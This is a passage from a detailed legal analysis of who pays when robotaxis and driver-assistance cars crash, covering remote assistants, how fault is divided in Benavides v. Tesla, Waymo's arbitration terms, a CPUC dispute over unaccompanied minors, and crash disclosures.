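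A remote assistant has even less control than Vasquez had. The software determines which question the assistant gets, she may have only a few seconds and a video feed to answer it, and she sees nothing of the drive before or after. Koopman warns that a company might "hang an employee out to dry" rather than accept the blame. Waymo already withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This is sensible for safety, but it also treats the mistake as the assistant's own.

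Prosecution of a remote assistant seems unlikely for now. Criminal negligence usually requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and one wrong click in a few seconds would rarely qualify. Some states might treat a remote *driver* differently, since Alabama's law makes the person driving a truck remotely its operator. American prosecutors would also struggle to bring an agent from the Philippines to court. And a company that blamed its remote assistant would contradict its statement to Markey that the ADS makes the driving decisions.

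Tesla's safety monitors are in a position closer to Vasquez's because they ride in the car. Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager who oversaw its self-driving tests in Houston, sued the company in July 2026, alleging "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). IT之家's *被解雇的特斯拉FSD区域经理起诉前东家，直言Robotaxi是“移动的危险* (2026), a Chinese report on the suit, reports his claim that he ended up managing 38 safety operators, although Tesla's benchmark was 15 per manager. He says that when an incident woke him one night, he gave an operator unsafe instructions, and the operator stayed at a dangerous scene for an hour. He also says Tesla fired him after he reported the problem.

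These are allegations, and they concern a period that ended in May 2025, before Tesla launched its paid service. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) describes the operators as overseeing Tesla's robotaxis, but they rode in test cars. The suit is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the Austin service. It does show that after a monitor misses a hazard, a victim's lawyer should look for evidence that managers knew the staff were overstretched. If they knew, the company was careless too, and the monitor should not bear all the blame.

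### Who pays for the remote worker's mistake

If the worker who answered "green" is the company's employee and was careless, the company is vicariously liable for her mistake. Gallun says that the traditional rule would work this way for an employee who operates a vehicle remotely, but that statutes naming the ADS as the driver leave it unclear how the rule applies to remote *assistance*.

Negligence law can apply to people who are not driving. If a construction flagger carelessly waves a car into oncoming traffic, a court can hold the flagger's employer liable. The company would argue that its agent owed the cyclist no duty of care because the agent was not driving, but the cyclist's lawyer could compare an agent who tells a stopped car that it may go to the flagger.

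The company might also argue that the ADS made the final decision. This argument would help the agent more than the company, because the company built the ADS. If a jury blames the agent for half of the cyclist's $200,000 loss and a software defect for the other half, the company owes $100,000 as the agent's employer and $100,000 as the maker of the ADS. That is the same $200,000 it would have owed if the agent had never been involved.

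The division matters more if she works for a vendor. The company could then argue, as Uber did about its drivers, that the careless party was an independent contractor, and try to make the vendor pay her $100,000. That defense looks weak for Waymo because it directly supervises the vendors' agents and its own managers help check the quality of their work, which suggests the kind of control that courts look for in an employer. California's rule that a licensed highway carrier cannot delegate its safety duties may also block the defense. Elsewhere, a vendor contract could reduce the company's share, and the vendor might have little money or be hard to sue from the United States.

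The agent's mistake makes the cyclist's case easier in one respect, because he no longer has to explain why a neural network misread a light. The log should contain the question, the video she saw and her answer, and jurors can judge for themselves whether a careful person would have said "green". Widen and Koopman want to make this kind of inexpensive negligence claim possible for the software's own driving.

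The cyclist is worst off if he cannot prove a defect and the agent was reasonably careful. Glare on the video, for example, may have made the light look green. Yoshida's *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* reports Koopman's fear that victims will be left with nothing if companies deny that remote staff have any safety role and product claims prove too expensive. In his own essay, Koopman goes further. He says that if an operator in Central America wrongly told a robotaxi in Oklahoma to proceed and it killed a pedestrian, "literally nobody" would be responsible. That is too strong, because the company can still be negligent in how it set up the work. The cyclist's lawyer could ask why the company let an agent send a car into an intersection after a single glance at a poor video, and whether earlier wrong answers had warned it of the danger.

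## Dividing blame and damages between several parties

A remote worker's wrong answer, a software fault and a cyclist's missing lights can all contribute to one crash. To decide who pays, someone has to assign each cause a percentage of the blame. A large share usually goes to the human driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have.

### How a jury or an insurer splits a loss

Jurors usually value the whole loss before they divide it. The family of Walter Huang, who died when his Tesla hit a highway crash cushion in 2018, sued Tesla and Caltrans, California's road agency. On the form reproduced in Trellis' *Special Verdict Form*, jurors were to set the family's losses and then divide 100 percent of the fault among the parties. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury filled in the form.

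Jurors set the percentages without a formula. They weigh how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the harm, then bargain with one another. Insurers negotiate their own split. Each company's adjuster studies the police report, the witness statements and any video, then proposes a division. If the two sides cannot agree, many American insurers take the dispute to an industry arbitrator. A robotaxi's recordings should shorten those talks if the company shares them.

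The percentages do not settle who actually pays, because one of the parties may have no money. Suppose a jury values a cyclist's loss at $1 million, of which $400,000 is medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 is pain and suffering. It finds a robotaxi company 60% responsible and a penniless stranger 40%. What the cyclist can collect from the company depends on the state:

- In Florida he can generally collect $600,000, because each party owes only its own share.
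- In California he can collect $760,000. Since 1986 a defendant there can be made to pay all of the economic losses, but only its own share of the pain and suffering.
- In Texas he can collect the full $1 million, because a defendant that is more than 50% responsible can be made to pay everything. The company may then pursue the stranger for his share.

To estimate what a robotaxi company will pay, a lawyer needs to know the state's rule for dividing damages and guess what percentage of the blame the jury will assign to each party.

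### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented case of blame being divided between a human and a driving system involved a car that needed human supervision. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

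McGee had settled a separate case with the claimants before Tesla went to trial in 2025, so he was not a defendant. Florida jurors can still assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case, and this jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and monitored drivers' attention better. They also said the car should have braked for the SUV. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

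Tesla (2025) set out the calculation when it asked the judge to throw out the verdict. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $35 million and $24 million, and Angulo's losses at $70 million. Compensatory damages totaled $129 million, $20 million more than the claimants had requested. Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million.

McGee's 67% share of the damages came to $86.43 million, and the claimants cannot collect any of it from Tesla. They probably received far less than that from McGee, since few drivers have that much money or insurance.

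The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Punitive damages are based on a defendant's own conduct, so the jury did not divide them between Tesla and McGee. They make up more than four-fifths of the $242.57 million judgment. The claimants had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

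In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supported" it and Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

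Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, and part of the appeal concerns which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Business and insurance groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that she should have used Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows only $127.71 million. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked for the same reduction if the court does not reverse the judgment entirely. If Tesla won on this point alone, it would still owe about $170 million in total.

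Tesla also has a stronger argument that would remove the punitive damages altogether. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case over another Autopilot crash, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Federal judges applying Florida law normally have to follow such rulings, so the $200 million in punitive damages is probably the least secure part of the judgment.

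### The same crash with no driver

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody on board had run the same stop sign at the same speed and hit the same two people, and a Florida jury had valued their losses at the same $129 million.

| | Actual verdict | Hypothetical: jury finds a defect or carelessness, and blames nobody else | Hypothetical: claimants prove neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share | $86.43 million | No driver | No driver |
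| Company's share | $42.57 million | $129 million | $0 |
| Florida's limit on punitive damages | $127.71 million or $387 million, depending on the appeal | $387 million on either reading | No punitive damages |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Unknown | $0 |

If the claimants proved their case, the company would owe about three times what Tesla owes in compensatory damages, and they could collect all of it from one solvent company. The case would also be easier to prove, because a system that drives through a stop sign at 62 mph has failed at its own task, whereas Autopilot's designers could say that stopping was McGee's job. If a road agency had let bushes hide the sign, the jury might assign the agency 20% of the blame, and the company's share would fall to $103.2 million.

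If they proved neither a defect nor carelessness, they would get nothing from the company, whereas the real claimants could at least pursue a negligent driver.

The dispute over the punitive limit would disappear because, with no driver's share to subtract, three times the company's share would equal three times the whole loss. To win any punitive damages, the claimants would still need clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct, which the absence of a driver does not provide.

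A jury in the hypothetical case would be judging a different mistake from McGee's and might assign it a different share of the blame, so the middle column does not show his 67% passing to the company. The jury in his case blamed him for looking for a phone with his foot on the accelerator, which no robotaxi does.

Much of the evidence in *Benavides* also concerned the relationship between driver and car, including warnings McGee had not read, a system that checked whether his hands were on the wheel, and a product name that many people think exaggerates what the car can do. None of that evidence would matter in a car with no driver. The 33% is one jury's view of how responsible a carmaker should be for a customer's inattention, so it is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a robotaxi.

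The business groups' main policy argument does not apply to robotaxis either. They warn that such verdicts will lead carmakers to leave out driver-assistance features, since Tesla might have reduced its exposure to liability by offering none. A robotaxi company cannot leave out the system that drives the car.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the claimants, expects the driver's absence to hurt companies. She said on a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla had escaped responsibility by blaming drivers, but that with real self-driving "there's no scapegoat". Tesla attached a transcript of the podcast to its motion. She is right that a company could no longer blame the driver, but it could still blame a passenger, a contractor or another motorist.

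The victims in the case were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, as many robotaxi victims would be. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and a driver found 67% responsible would collect nothing in most states.

The other is the argument over crash data. The claimants accused Tesla of withholding recordings, and Cummings thinks the jury set the punitive damages with that in mind. Tesla denies any cover-up and points out that Judge Bloom found no bad faith and ruled the accusation irrelevant to punitive damages. But that ruling came after the jury had heard the evidence. A robotaxi company would face the same suspicion if recordings went missing.

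### A cyclist, a passenger and a car door

Jenifer Hanki's suit against Waymo is a better guide, because nobody was driving and several parties may share the blame. She says she hit a door that a passenger had opened on one Waymo, and that the impact threw her into a second Waymo, which was crossing the bicycle lane to drop off its passengers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* lists her alleged injuries as damage to her brain, spine and soft tissue.

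The person who opened the door is an obvious candidate for blame, since California law forbids opening a car door into traffic unless it is reasonably safe. Hanki's complaint, published by Bay Area Bicycle Law, does not name that person. It lists Waymo, Alphabet and 30 unnamed defendants. She alleges that the passengers left the scene with the companies' encouragement, and that the companies later declined to identify them.

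In California, as in Florida, a defendant can ask jurors to blame someone who is not in court, so even if Hanki left the passenger out of the suit, Waymo could argue that the passenger was partly at fault. If Waymo bore any fault, Hanki could collect all of her medical costs and lost earnings from it. But each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to the passenger would reduce what Waymo owed for her pain and suffering. After a brain injury, pain and suffering could be the larger part of her loss, and she may never find the passenger to collect the rest.

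Her best argument for giving most of the blame to Waymo is where the car stopped. She says a sign at the curb banned stopping at all times, except by six-wheel commercial vehicles. She quotes a safety plan in which Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that its car "factors in compliance with applicable stopping, standing, and parking laws". If the sign reads as she describes, Waymo will find it hard to defend stopping there, a choice the passenger did not make.

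The arguments about the exit warning are more evenly balanced. A careful taxi driver might check the mirror and tell a passenger to wait for a bicycle. Hanki argues that Waymo gave this job to its exit-warning system, which failed. Waymo could answer that any adult should look before opening a door, with or without an alert. A jury might well accept both points. It would then divide the blame a human driver would have carried between the company and the passenger.

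Waymo ran both the car that stopped in the wrong place and the car that blocked the lane, so it would pay both shares of the damages. If two human taxi drivers had been involved, the jury would have to divide that blame between them, and their insurers would argue over the split.

No ruling on the merits, settlement or verdict appears to have followed since Hanki filed the suit in June 2025.

### Experiments on blame

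Because there are so few verdicts to study, psychologists have asked people to divide the blame for invented crashes. In the best-known study, Edmond Awad and colleagues' *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), participants read short descriptions of a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine.

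The researchers also varied who made the mistake. In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly intervened, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

In a study by Awad and colleagues, participants assigned blame for crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had erred, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient toward faulty technology in these cars, and that federal rules might regulate them better than verdicts could.

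The 67/33 split in *Benavides* fits that finding but only weakly supports it, because McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain the split by itself. The $200 million in punitive damages fits the finding poorly, because jurors who blamed McGee twice as much as the company still chose to punish the company severely. Asking them only about blame would not have shown this.

Awad's finding does not apply directly to an empty robotaxi, because no human shares control of it. It may apply when a remote assistant gives the car a bad answer and the software fails to reject it. If jurors behave like Awad's participants, they will put most of the blame on the assistant. That could cost the victim money if the assistant works for a vendor.

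When the machine drives alone, the bias seems to reverse. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes by automated vehicles with mistakes by human drivers. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but blamed the automated vehicles more.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how people assign liability when somebody else caused the crash in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025). Across three experiments, participants judged the company behind a blameless autonomous vehicle more liable than a blameless human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. The researchers attribute this to the attention an autonomous vehicle attracts, which leads people to imagine what it could have done to avoid the crash.

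This could matter in a case like the November 2026 crash in Phoenix, where a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo. People might ask why a robotaxi had not moved out of the way, particularly if its maker advertises its ability to see in every direction, though few would ask that of a human driver waiting at an intersection. A company could then pay for part of a crash it did not cause.

These experiments reveal first reactions better than they predict verdicts. A participant reads a few sentences and accepts them as true. In a trial, the parties spend days or weeks disputing what the car detected and when, and the judge tells jurors which questions the law allows them to consider. Jurors must also persuade one another, which may weaken or strengthen a shared bias. They know that the percentages they assign will be converted into sums of money, while a participant's rating on a blame scale has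 no financial effect.

Lawyers can still use the results, because first reactions influence which jurors they try to exclude and how much a company offers to settle. But a difference between two average ratings doesn't mean a jury would shift blame by the same number of percentage points.

### The missing robotaxi verdicts

No jury appears to have returned a public verdict against a robotaxi company over a crash caused by its driving system. Cruise settled with the pedestrian its car dragged, GM settled with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson, and some passengers' claims may go to private arbitration. A settlement normally sets one sum of money without dividing fault by percentage. Even when the amount leaks, an outsider cannot tell how much of it reflects the company's fault and how much its wish to avoid a trial.

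The first verdicts may make robotaxi companies look less responsible than they are across all their crashes, because a company has the strongest reason to settle when its own data shows that its car drove badly, and the strongest reason to go to trial when another road user was mainly at fault. Companies also misjudge their chances, as Tesla seems to have done when it turned down a $60 million settlement.

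## Testing an operator's claim that it accepts liability

Without verdicts, outsiders often judge a robotaxi company by its promises. A promise to "accept liability" can mean anything from "we will pay what a court orders" to "we will pay whenever our car drives badly". A company that means only the first has promised no more than the law already requires.

Four checks help to establish what a company means:

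1. *Its public statements.* Find the exact words, who said them, and any condition, such as "if our technology is at fault".
2. *Its customer terms.* Look for caps on damages, arbitration clauses, and indemnities, which oblige the customer to cover the company's losses.
3. *Its arguments in court and before regulators.* See whom it blames when money or a permit is at stake.
4. *Its disclosures after a crash.* See whether an outsider could work out from them what the car did.

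A company that fully accepted liability would publish a promise that an injured stranger could enforce without proving a defect or carelessness. None of the companies below appears to have published one.

### Mercedes-Benz and Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz doesn't run robotaxis, but its case shows why the first two checks belong together. In March 2022, its executives told the magazine Road & Track that the company would accept legal responsibility for what a car did under its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. The magazine wrote that a driver who switched it on was "no longer legally liable for the car's operation until it disengages". Other outlets repeated the story, and Changing Lanes admits having long cited Mercedes as a model.

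Koopman disagreed in a September 2023 post titled "No, Mercedes-Benz will NOT take the blame for a Drive Pilot crash". In his reading, Mercedes had agreed to accept liability only for product defects, which the law already required, and not for negligent driving by the system, so a person hurt by a bad maneuver would still have had to prove a defect.

The American subscription terms, last updated in March 2024, give the customer even less protection. As Changing Lanes describes them, the driver remains a "fallback-ready user", responsible at all times for her own actions. Mercedes limits what it owes on every kind of claim, including negligence and product liability. The customer's insurance pays first, and the terms waive subrogation, so her insurer may be unable to recover the money from Mercedes. She must also take disputes to arbitration and give up class actions.

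These terms bind only subscribers, so a pedestrian hit by the car can sue Mercedes as if the terms did not exist. But Mercedes could still tell a jury that the driver should have taken over. A robotaxi company can't make that argument because its car has no driver.

### Waymo's promise and its terms of service

Changing Lanes presents Waymo as the opposite of Mercedes. It reports that Waymo accepts "operational liability", acts as the legal operator in every market, and keeps responsibility for the automated driving system even where Uber handles the fleet, but it doesn't quote a promise from Waymo. Google's statement to *60 Minutes* in 2015 applied only if its technology was at fault. In 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that the automated driving system is responsible for the driving, which doesn't establish who pays.

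An operator's contract with its customers is more informative than its claim to accept liability. In terms dated October 25, 2023, Waymo (2023) caps its total liability to a customer at what she paid for the ride. The cap does not apply to an injury to the extent that Waymo's negligence or "a defect in our Services" caused it. It also does not apply to gross negligence or intentional misconduct, or where the law forbids such limits.

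An injured passenger can therefore still claim the full $200,000, but she has to prove negligence or a defect, as she would without a contract. Changing Lanes credits Waymo with accepting predictable liability "in contract", but the 2023 terms don't support that. Under those terms the passenger keeps her ordinary claims, which is better than what Mercedes offers its subscribers, but Waymo doesn't promise to pay just because its car drove badly.

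Waymo's terms could also reduce what a passenger recovers, because the exception for negligence and defects does not cover harm to the extent that a third party caused it. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss, a cyclist in California could collect $760,000 from a robotaxi company that was 60% responsible, including part of the share of a third party who could not pay. A passenger with the same injuries might collect only $600,000 if an arbitrator enforced Waymo's terms as written.

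The account holder is "fully responsible" for what her guests do. If a guest carelessly opens a door into a cyclist, Waymo can use the indemnity clause to ask the account holder to cover the share of the injury that the guest caused. Jenifer Hanki's case against Waymo concerns this kind of accident. Waymo could in theory ask whoever booked that ride to pay, although it may see little advantage in suing its customers.

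Under the terms, passengers also acknowledge that the driving system "may function erratically or improperly". A defense lawyer could argue that a passenger who agreed to this accepted the risk of a crash. The exception for negligence and defects should defeat that argument in most cases.

Waymo can change its terms with immediate effect, so a lawyer needs the version in force on the day of the ride. Cowan opened an account on March 22, 2026, and found that the terms still included the arbitration clause and the wording on guests.

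A passenger in Austin or Atlanta who books a Waymo through Uber's app also accepts a second contract, Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use*, which requires individual arbitration with Uber and treats autonomous vehicles as a third-party service. Waymo also wrote its 2023 terms to cover rides booked through other companies' platforms. The passenger may therefore have to arbitrate against each company separately, with Uber pointing out that Waymo supplied the driving. If Waymo keeps responsibility for the ADS, it should not dispute that point.

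### Account holders, guests and bystanders

An arbitration clause replaces the judge and jury with a private arbitrator. Under Waymo's 2023 clause, one arbitrator from JAMS, a dispute-resolution company, decides each case confidentially. The passenger helps choose the arbitrator and pays no more than $250 in filing fees, while Waymo pays the rest of JAMS's charges. She can demand relevant documents and win anything a court could award, but she cannot bring a class action or combine her case with another passenger's. Small claims and claims over sexual assault by Waymo's staff can still go to court.

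Arbitration can turn out well for the person who was hurt or their family. An arbitrator awarded Emily Normandin-Parker's parents $40 million against Uber. Arbitration does more harm to other people, because courts create precedent and arbitration often doesn't, as Continuance's *Driverless Trucks and Robotaxis* argues. The public knows about the Uber award only because the family's lawyers released it. If one software fault injured five passengers in five cities, each would have to prove the fault alone and in private in arbitration.

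Lawyers sometimes respond to arbitration requirements by filing many individual cases. A federal judge ruled in 2023 that four Tesla owners had to arbitrate because they had accepted the company's terms when they bought their cars online. Their lawyer then said he was ready to file thousands of separate arbitrations, according to Carrier Management (2023). Waymo would face large fees if its passengers did the same, but this would require thousands of passengers with similar complaints.

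Whether the clause applies at all depends on who was hurt.

Cowan, who represents injured people, considers the arbitration clause enforceable against an *account holder*, who has clicked "I agree". An account holder can opt out by emailing Waymo within 30 days of first accepting the terms. Later changes to the terms restart that period only if Waymo materially changes the arbitration clause. A passenger injured two years after she signed up has almost certainly missed the deadline.

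A *guest* has not clicked to accept the operator's terms. Waymo's terms are still written to bind "a guest in a ride requested by another user", and they make the account holder responsible for getting guests to agree. Avride's *Terms of Service* similarly require the customer to obtain her passengers' consent before each ride, but few people read a contract to their friends before getting into a car. Cowan expects that whether a guest is bound will depend on the facts, such as whether the guest knew of the clause, had often ridden as a guest or was a minor.

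A recent ruling in Virginia favors guests. Ying Feng's son used his Uber account to order her a ride in August 2022. She alleges that the driver assaulted her and drove in a way that threw her from the car. Uber asked the court to send her claims to arbitration because her son had accepted its terms. The judge refused in Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Ying Feng v. Uber Technologies, Inc., et al* (2026), for several reasons:

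- Feng had done nothing to show that she agreed to arbitrate.
- Her son had not accepted the terms on her behalf or under her control.
- She was not trying to enforce any other part of the contract.
- A person who benefits from someone else's contract does not take on its duties merely by benefiting.

The judge acknowledged that in 2024 a colleague on the same court had taken the opposite view of the last point. The decision comes from a trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere. Waymo also has a somewhat better argument than Uber had, because its terms mention guests and it requires the account holder to ride with them, so a guest has more opportunity to learn about the terms. But a contract between Waymo and the account holder cannot by itself prove that the guest agreed to anything.

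A bystander can usually go to court. Hanki filed her case in San Francisco Superior Court and demanded a jury, according to the complaint published by Bay Area Bicycle Law. Cowan says that people outside the car who have no Waymo account are not bound by the arbitration clause or by the term that sends other lawsuits to Santa Clara County courts.

Having a Waymo account may affect whether a crash victim can sue in court. A cyclist who took a Waymo to the airport last year agreed to arbitrate all disputes "arising out of or relating to" Waymo's services. If a Waymo hits him today, the company could argue that the clause covers the crash. A judge might well reject that argument, since the cyclist was not using the service at the time. His lawyer should still ask immediately whether he has an account, in case the 30 days to opt out of arbitration have not passed.

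### How the driver gave passengers a way into court

A passenger who had agreed to arbitrate with Uber could still sue her driver. Cowan says lawyers in ride-hailing cases could sue the driver in state court while they arbitrated against the company. The driver might have little money of his own, but he probably had insurance, and the lawsuit offered sworn testimony, a public record and a jury. A robotaxi passenger has no driver to sue, so she loses this option even if her case against the company is strong.

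In a tentative ruling in *Hassan Tahajodi, et al. vs Uber Technologies, Inc., et al*, the Ventura County Superior Court sent an injury case against Uber to arbitration and put the claims against an individual defendant on hold until the arbitration ended. A passenger in that position keeps her claim against the individual but may have to wait a long time to pursue it.

A passenger bound by Waymo's arbitration clause may still be able to sue someone else in court. A speeding motorist who hit the robotaxi, for example, never agreed to arbitrate with her and ordinarily cannot make her arbitrate. She might also sue the nearest substitute for the missing driver, a remote assistant who gave the car a wrong answer. Waymo would probably then ask the judge to apply the clause to its staff too, or at least to pause the lawsuit.

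An account holder whose only claim is against the robotaxi company will usually end up in private arbitration, unless lawmakers ban arbitration clauses, as some campaigners want. Removing the driver makes the company the obvious party to blame, but it also makes the evidence less likely to be heard in public.

### Waymo's argument about children riding alone

A dispute in California shows how Waymo argues when its customers break its rules. In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, required driverless operators to ensure that only adults could charter their cars. On March 27, 2026, branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) complained that Waymo routinely carries unaccompanied minors. They want the CPUC to fine Waymo and suspend its permit. The union has a commercial interest in winning because it represents Uber and Lyft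 drivers, who compete with Waymo.

Waymo admits that children have ridden alone in its cars but denies that this breaks the law, according to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026). Waymo says the rule stops minors from *chartering* a car, not from riding in one. On this reading, a mother who books a ride for her 12-year-old son violates Waymo's terms of service, but the company hasn't broken the rule. Waymo also accuses the union of "unclean hands" because ride-hailing drivers have carried unaccompanied minors too.

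CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026) records how Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, defended this position at a hearing on June 30. A judge asked whether the CPUC could penalize Waymo if its officers stopped a car and found a 12-year-old alone inside. Stoddard said it could not if Waymo did not know about the child and had tried to prevent such rides. He argued that holding Waymo strictly liable under such a vague rule would violate due process.

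When the judges then asked what Waymo knows, Stoddard agreed that the company can see inside its cars and knows where they are going, even if the destination is a middle school. He said that a camera check at the start of each ride looks for riders who appear to be underage, and that staff may then call the car and ask the rider's age. If the rider claims to be over 18, staff normally stop there, although they can still flag the ride. Waymo immediately suspends an account that belongs to a child. It warns an adult who sends a child alone and suspends the account after a second violation. The presiding judge, Leah Goldberg, called the distinction between chartering and riding "a little bit of wordplay".

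The history of the rule also counts against Waymo. In its reply to Waymo's motion to dismiss the case, SEIU (2026) quotes the 2020 decision in which the CPUC considered and refused Waymo's request for the narrower wording. The commission wrote, "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle", and warned that Waymo's version would create a loophole. Waymo's own safety plan, submitted for its permit, requires an adult account holder to accompany any rider under 18.

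Waymo has also changed its position on where the dispute belongs. In February 2026 it told the CPUC that a rulemaking, the process for writing new rules, was not the proper place to pursue alleged violations. When the union then filed its separate complaint, Waymo replied that the rulemaking was the better place. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because Waymo had also said that the CPUC could investigate on its own initiative. But Waymo now also argues that the commission has no authority to hear a formal complaint against it, because the statute on complaints refers to "public utilities". If Waymo won on every point, nobody outside the CPUC could start a case of this kind.

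The commission had not decided the case by early December. Its August schedule called for final briefs on December 7 and 23, and a decision within 60 days after that. The union cites penalties of $500 to $2,000 per violation.

The complaint is relevant because it concerns a check that human drivers used to make, although it does not involve a crash and a company can fight a permit rule while paying its crash victims promptly. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) reproduces 2016 plans in which Uber and Lyft relied on drivers to notice children and either ask their age or report the ride. A driver who kept carrying children could lose his account. Waymo has no driver to make this check or take the blame, so its own cameras and staff do the checking. It argues that the customer is at fault.

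If a child riding alone opened a door into a cyclist, Waymo could also argue that the parent who booked the ride had broken the terms, and use the indemnity clause to seek part of the money from her. The argument would be weaker in Phoenix, where Waymo offers accounts that let teenagers aged 14 to 17 ride without an adult.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclose after crashes

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, with a short narrative. The narrative is often the only public evidence of whether a robotaxi drove into something or was stopped when another car hit it.

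Waymo is open about crashes that it must report and more guarded about almost everything else, including the near misses that would help a victim show Waymo had been warned. Hawkins reports in *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret* that the company sued the California DMV in 2022 to stop the release of public records, and that a court let it keep some safety information secret. Waymo also refused to list remote-assistance incidents for Senator Markey. Changing Lanes, which contrasts Waymo's unredacted narratives with Tesla's, is therefore too generous when it writes of Waymo's incidents, "None of it is hidden".

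By mid-March 2026, Tesla had reported 15 crashes in its robotaxi service and had redacted all 15 narratives as confidential business information. No other major operator redacted its narratives completely, according to Changing Lanes. Tesla had also not disclosed how it insured the Austin service. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the unsupervised program had recorded no accident or injury "to date", but outsiders could not check this.

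Tesla probably no longer withholds every crash narrative. By July 2026 journalists were using NHTSA's data to describe individual Tesla crashes, including the three that happened with a remote worker in control. But the first of those three happened in July 2025, and the public waited at least eight months to learn that a person had been driving the car remotely. During those months, the victim of a similar crash would have had to sue to find out.

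The other three checks reveal less about Tesla's robotaxis than the company's critics suggest. Changing Lanes accuses Tesla of pushing liability outward "at every layer it can", but most of its evidence concerns cars that people buy and supervise. The purchase agreement requires arbitration and bans class actions, while the owner's manual and Tesla's defense in *Benavides* put responsibility on a human driver. None of this applies to a passenger in a Cybercab, whose rights depend on the terms she accepted in the Robotaxi app, or to a pedestrian, who accepted no terms. The evidence does show how Tesla tends to behave when it can blame someone else, but it has fewer people to blame when a car operates without a driver.

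### Cruise paid the victim and misled the regulators

A generous settlement doesn't show that a company accepts liability. Cruise settled with the woman its robotaxi dragged, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. This spared her a trial over whether the car was defective, but it also meant that no jury divided the blame between Cruise and the hit-and-run driver. Changing Lanes describes the settlement as an "acceptance of fault", although defendants normally settle without admitting fault.

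Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging, which was the most important fact. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept the regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though many people at Cruise already knew about it. The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the dragging.

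The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. The CPUC later fined the company $112,500, a tiny sum for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion in operating losses over eight years. Changing Lanes concludes that Cruise's lack of candor, not the settlement, destroyed it. The lack of candor probably does explain why Cruise lost its permits, but operating losses on that scale might eventually have ended the project anyway.

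Some accounts, including that of Changing Lanes, date the crash to May 2024 instead of October 2023. News of the settlement came out in May 2024, which may explain the mistake. The wrong date makes it look as if the DMV punished Cruise seven months before the crash.

The missing seconds of video mattered for liability as well as for safety. Cruise could plausibly blame the hit-and-run driver for most of the injuries the woman suffered before the robotaxi first stopped, but not for those she suffered when it started moving again with her underneath. If the full video had stayed hidden, an insurer or a jury would have assigned Cruise a much smaller share of the blame.

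## Judging whether the industry has shaped the rules

A company that wants to owe less after a crash can write careful terms of service, keep quiet about what its car did, or try to change the law. The last option raises a serious objection to the argument that liability moves to the developer, because developers pay only if the law makes them, and they help to write the law. In the worst version, which critics call *regulatory capture*, an industry shapes rules or regulators to serve itself instead of the public.

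Lobbying alone does not prove capture. Legislators who have never run a robotaxi fleet need to hear from people who have, and unions, insurers, disability groups and lawyers lobby on the same bills. Four questions help to separate capture from ordinary lobbying:

1. *Who drafted the text?* If a clause matches a company's own proposal, the company probably supplied it, though the clause may still be sensible.
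2. *Who gains, and at whose expense?* A rule that spares companies pointless paperwork differs from one that leaves victims with the bill.
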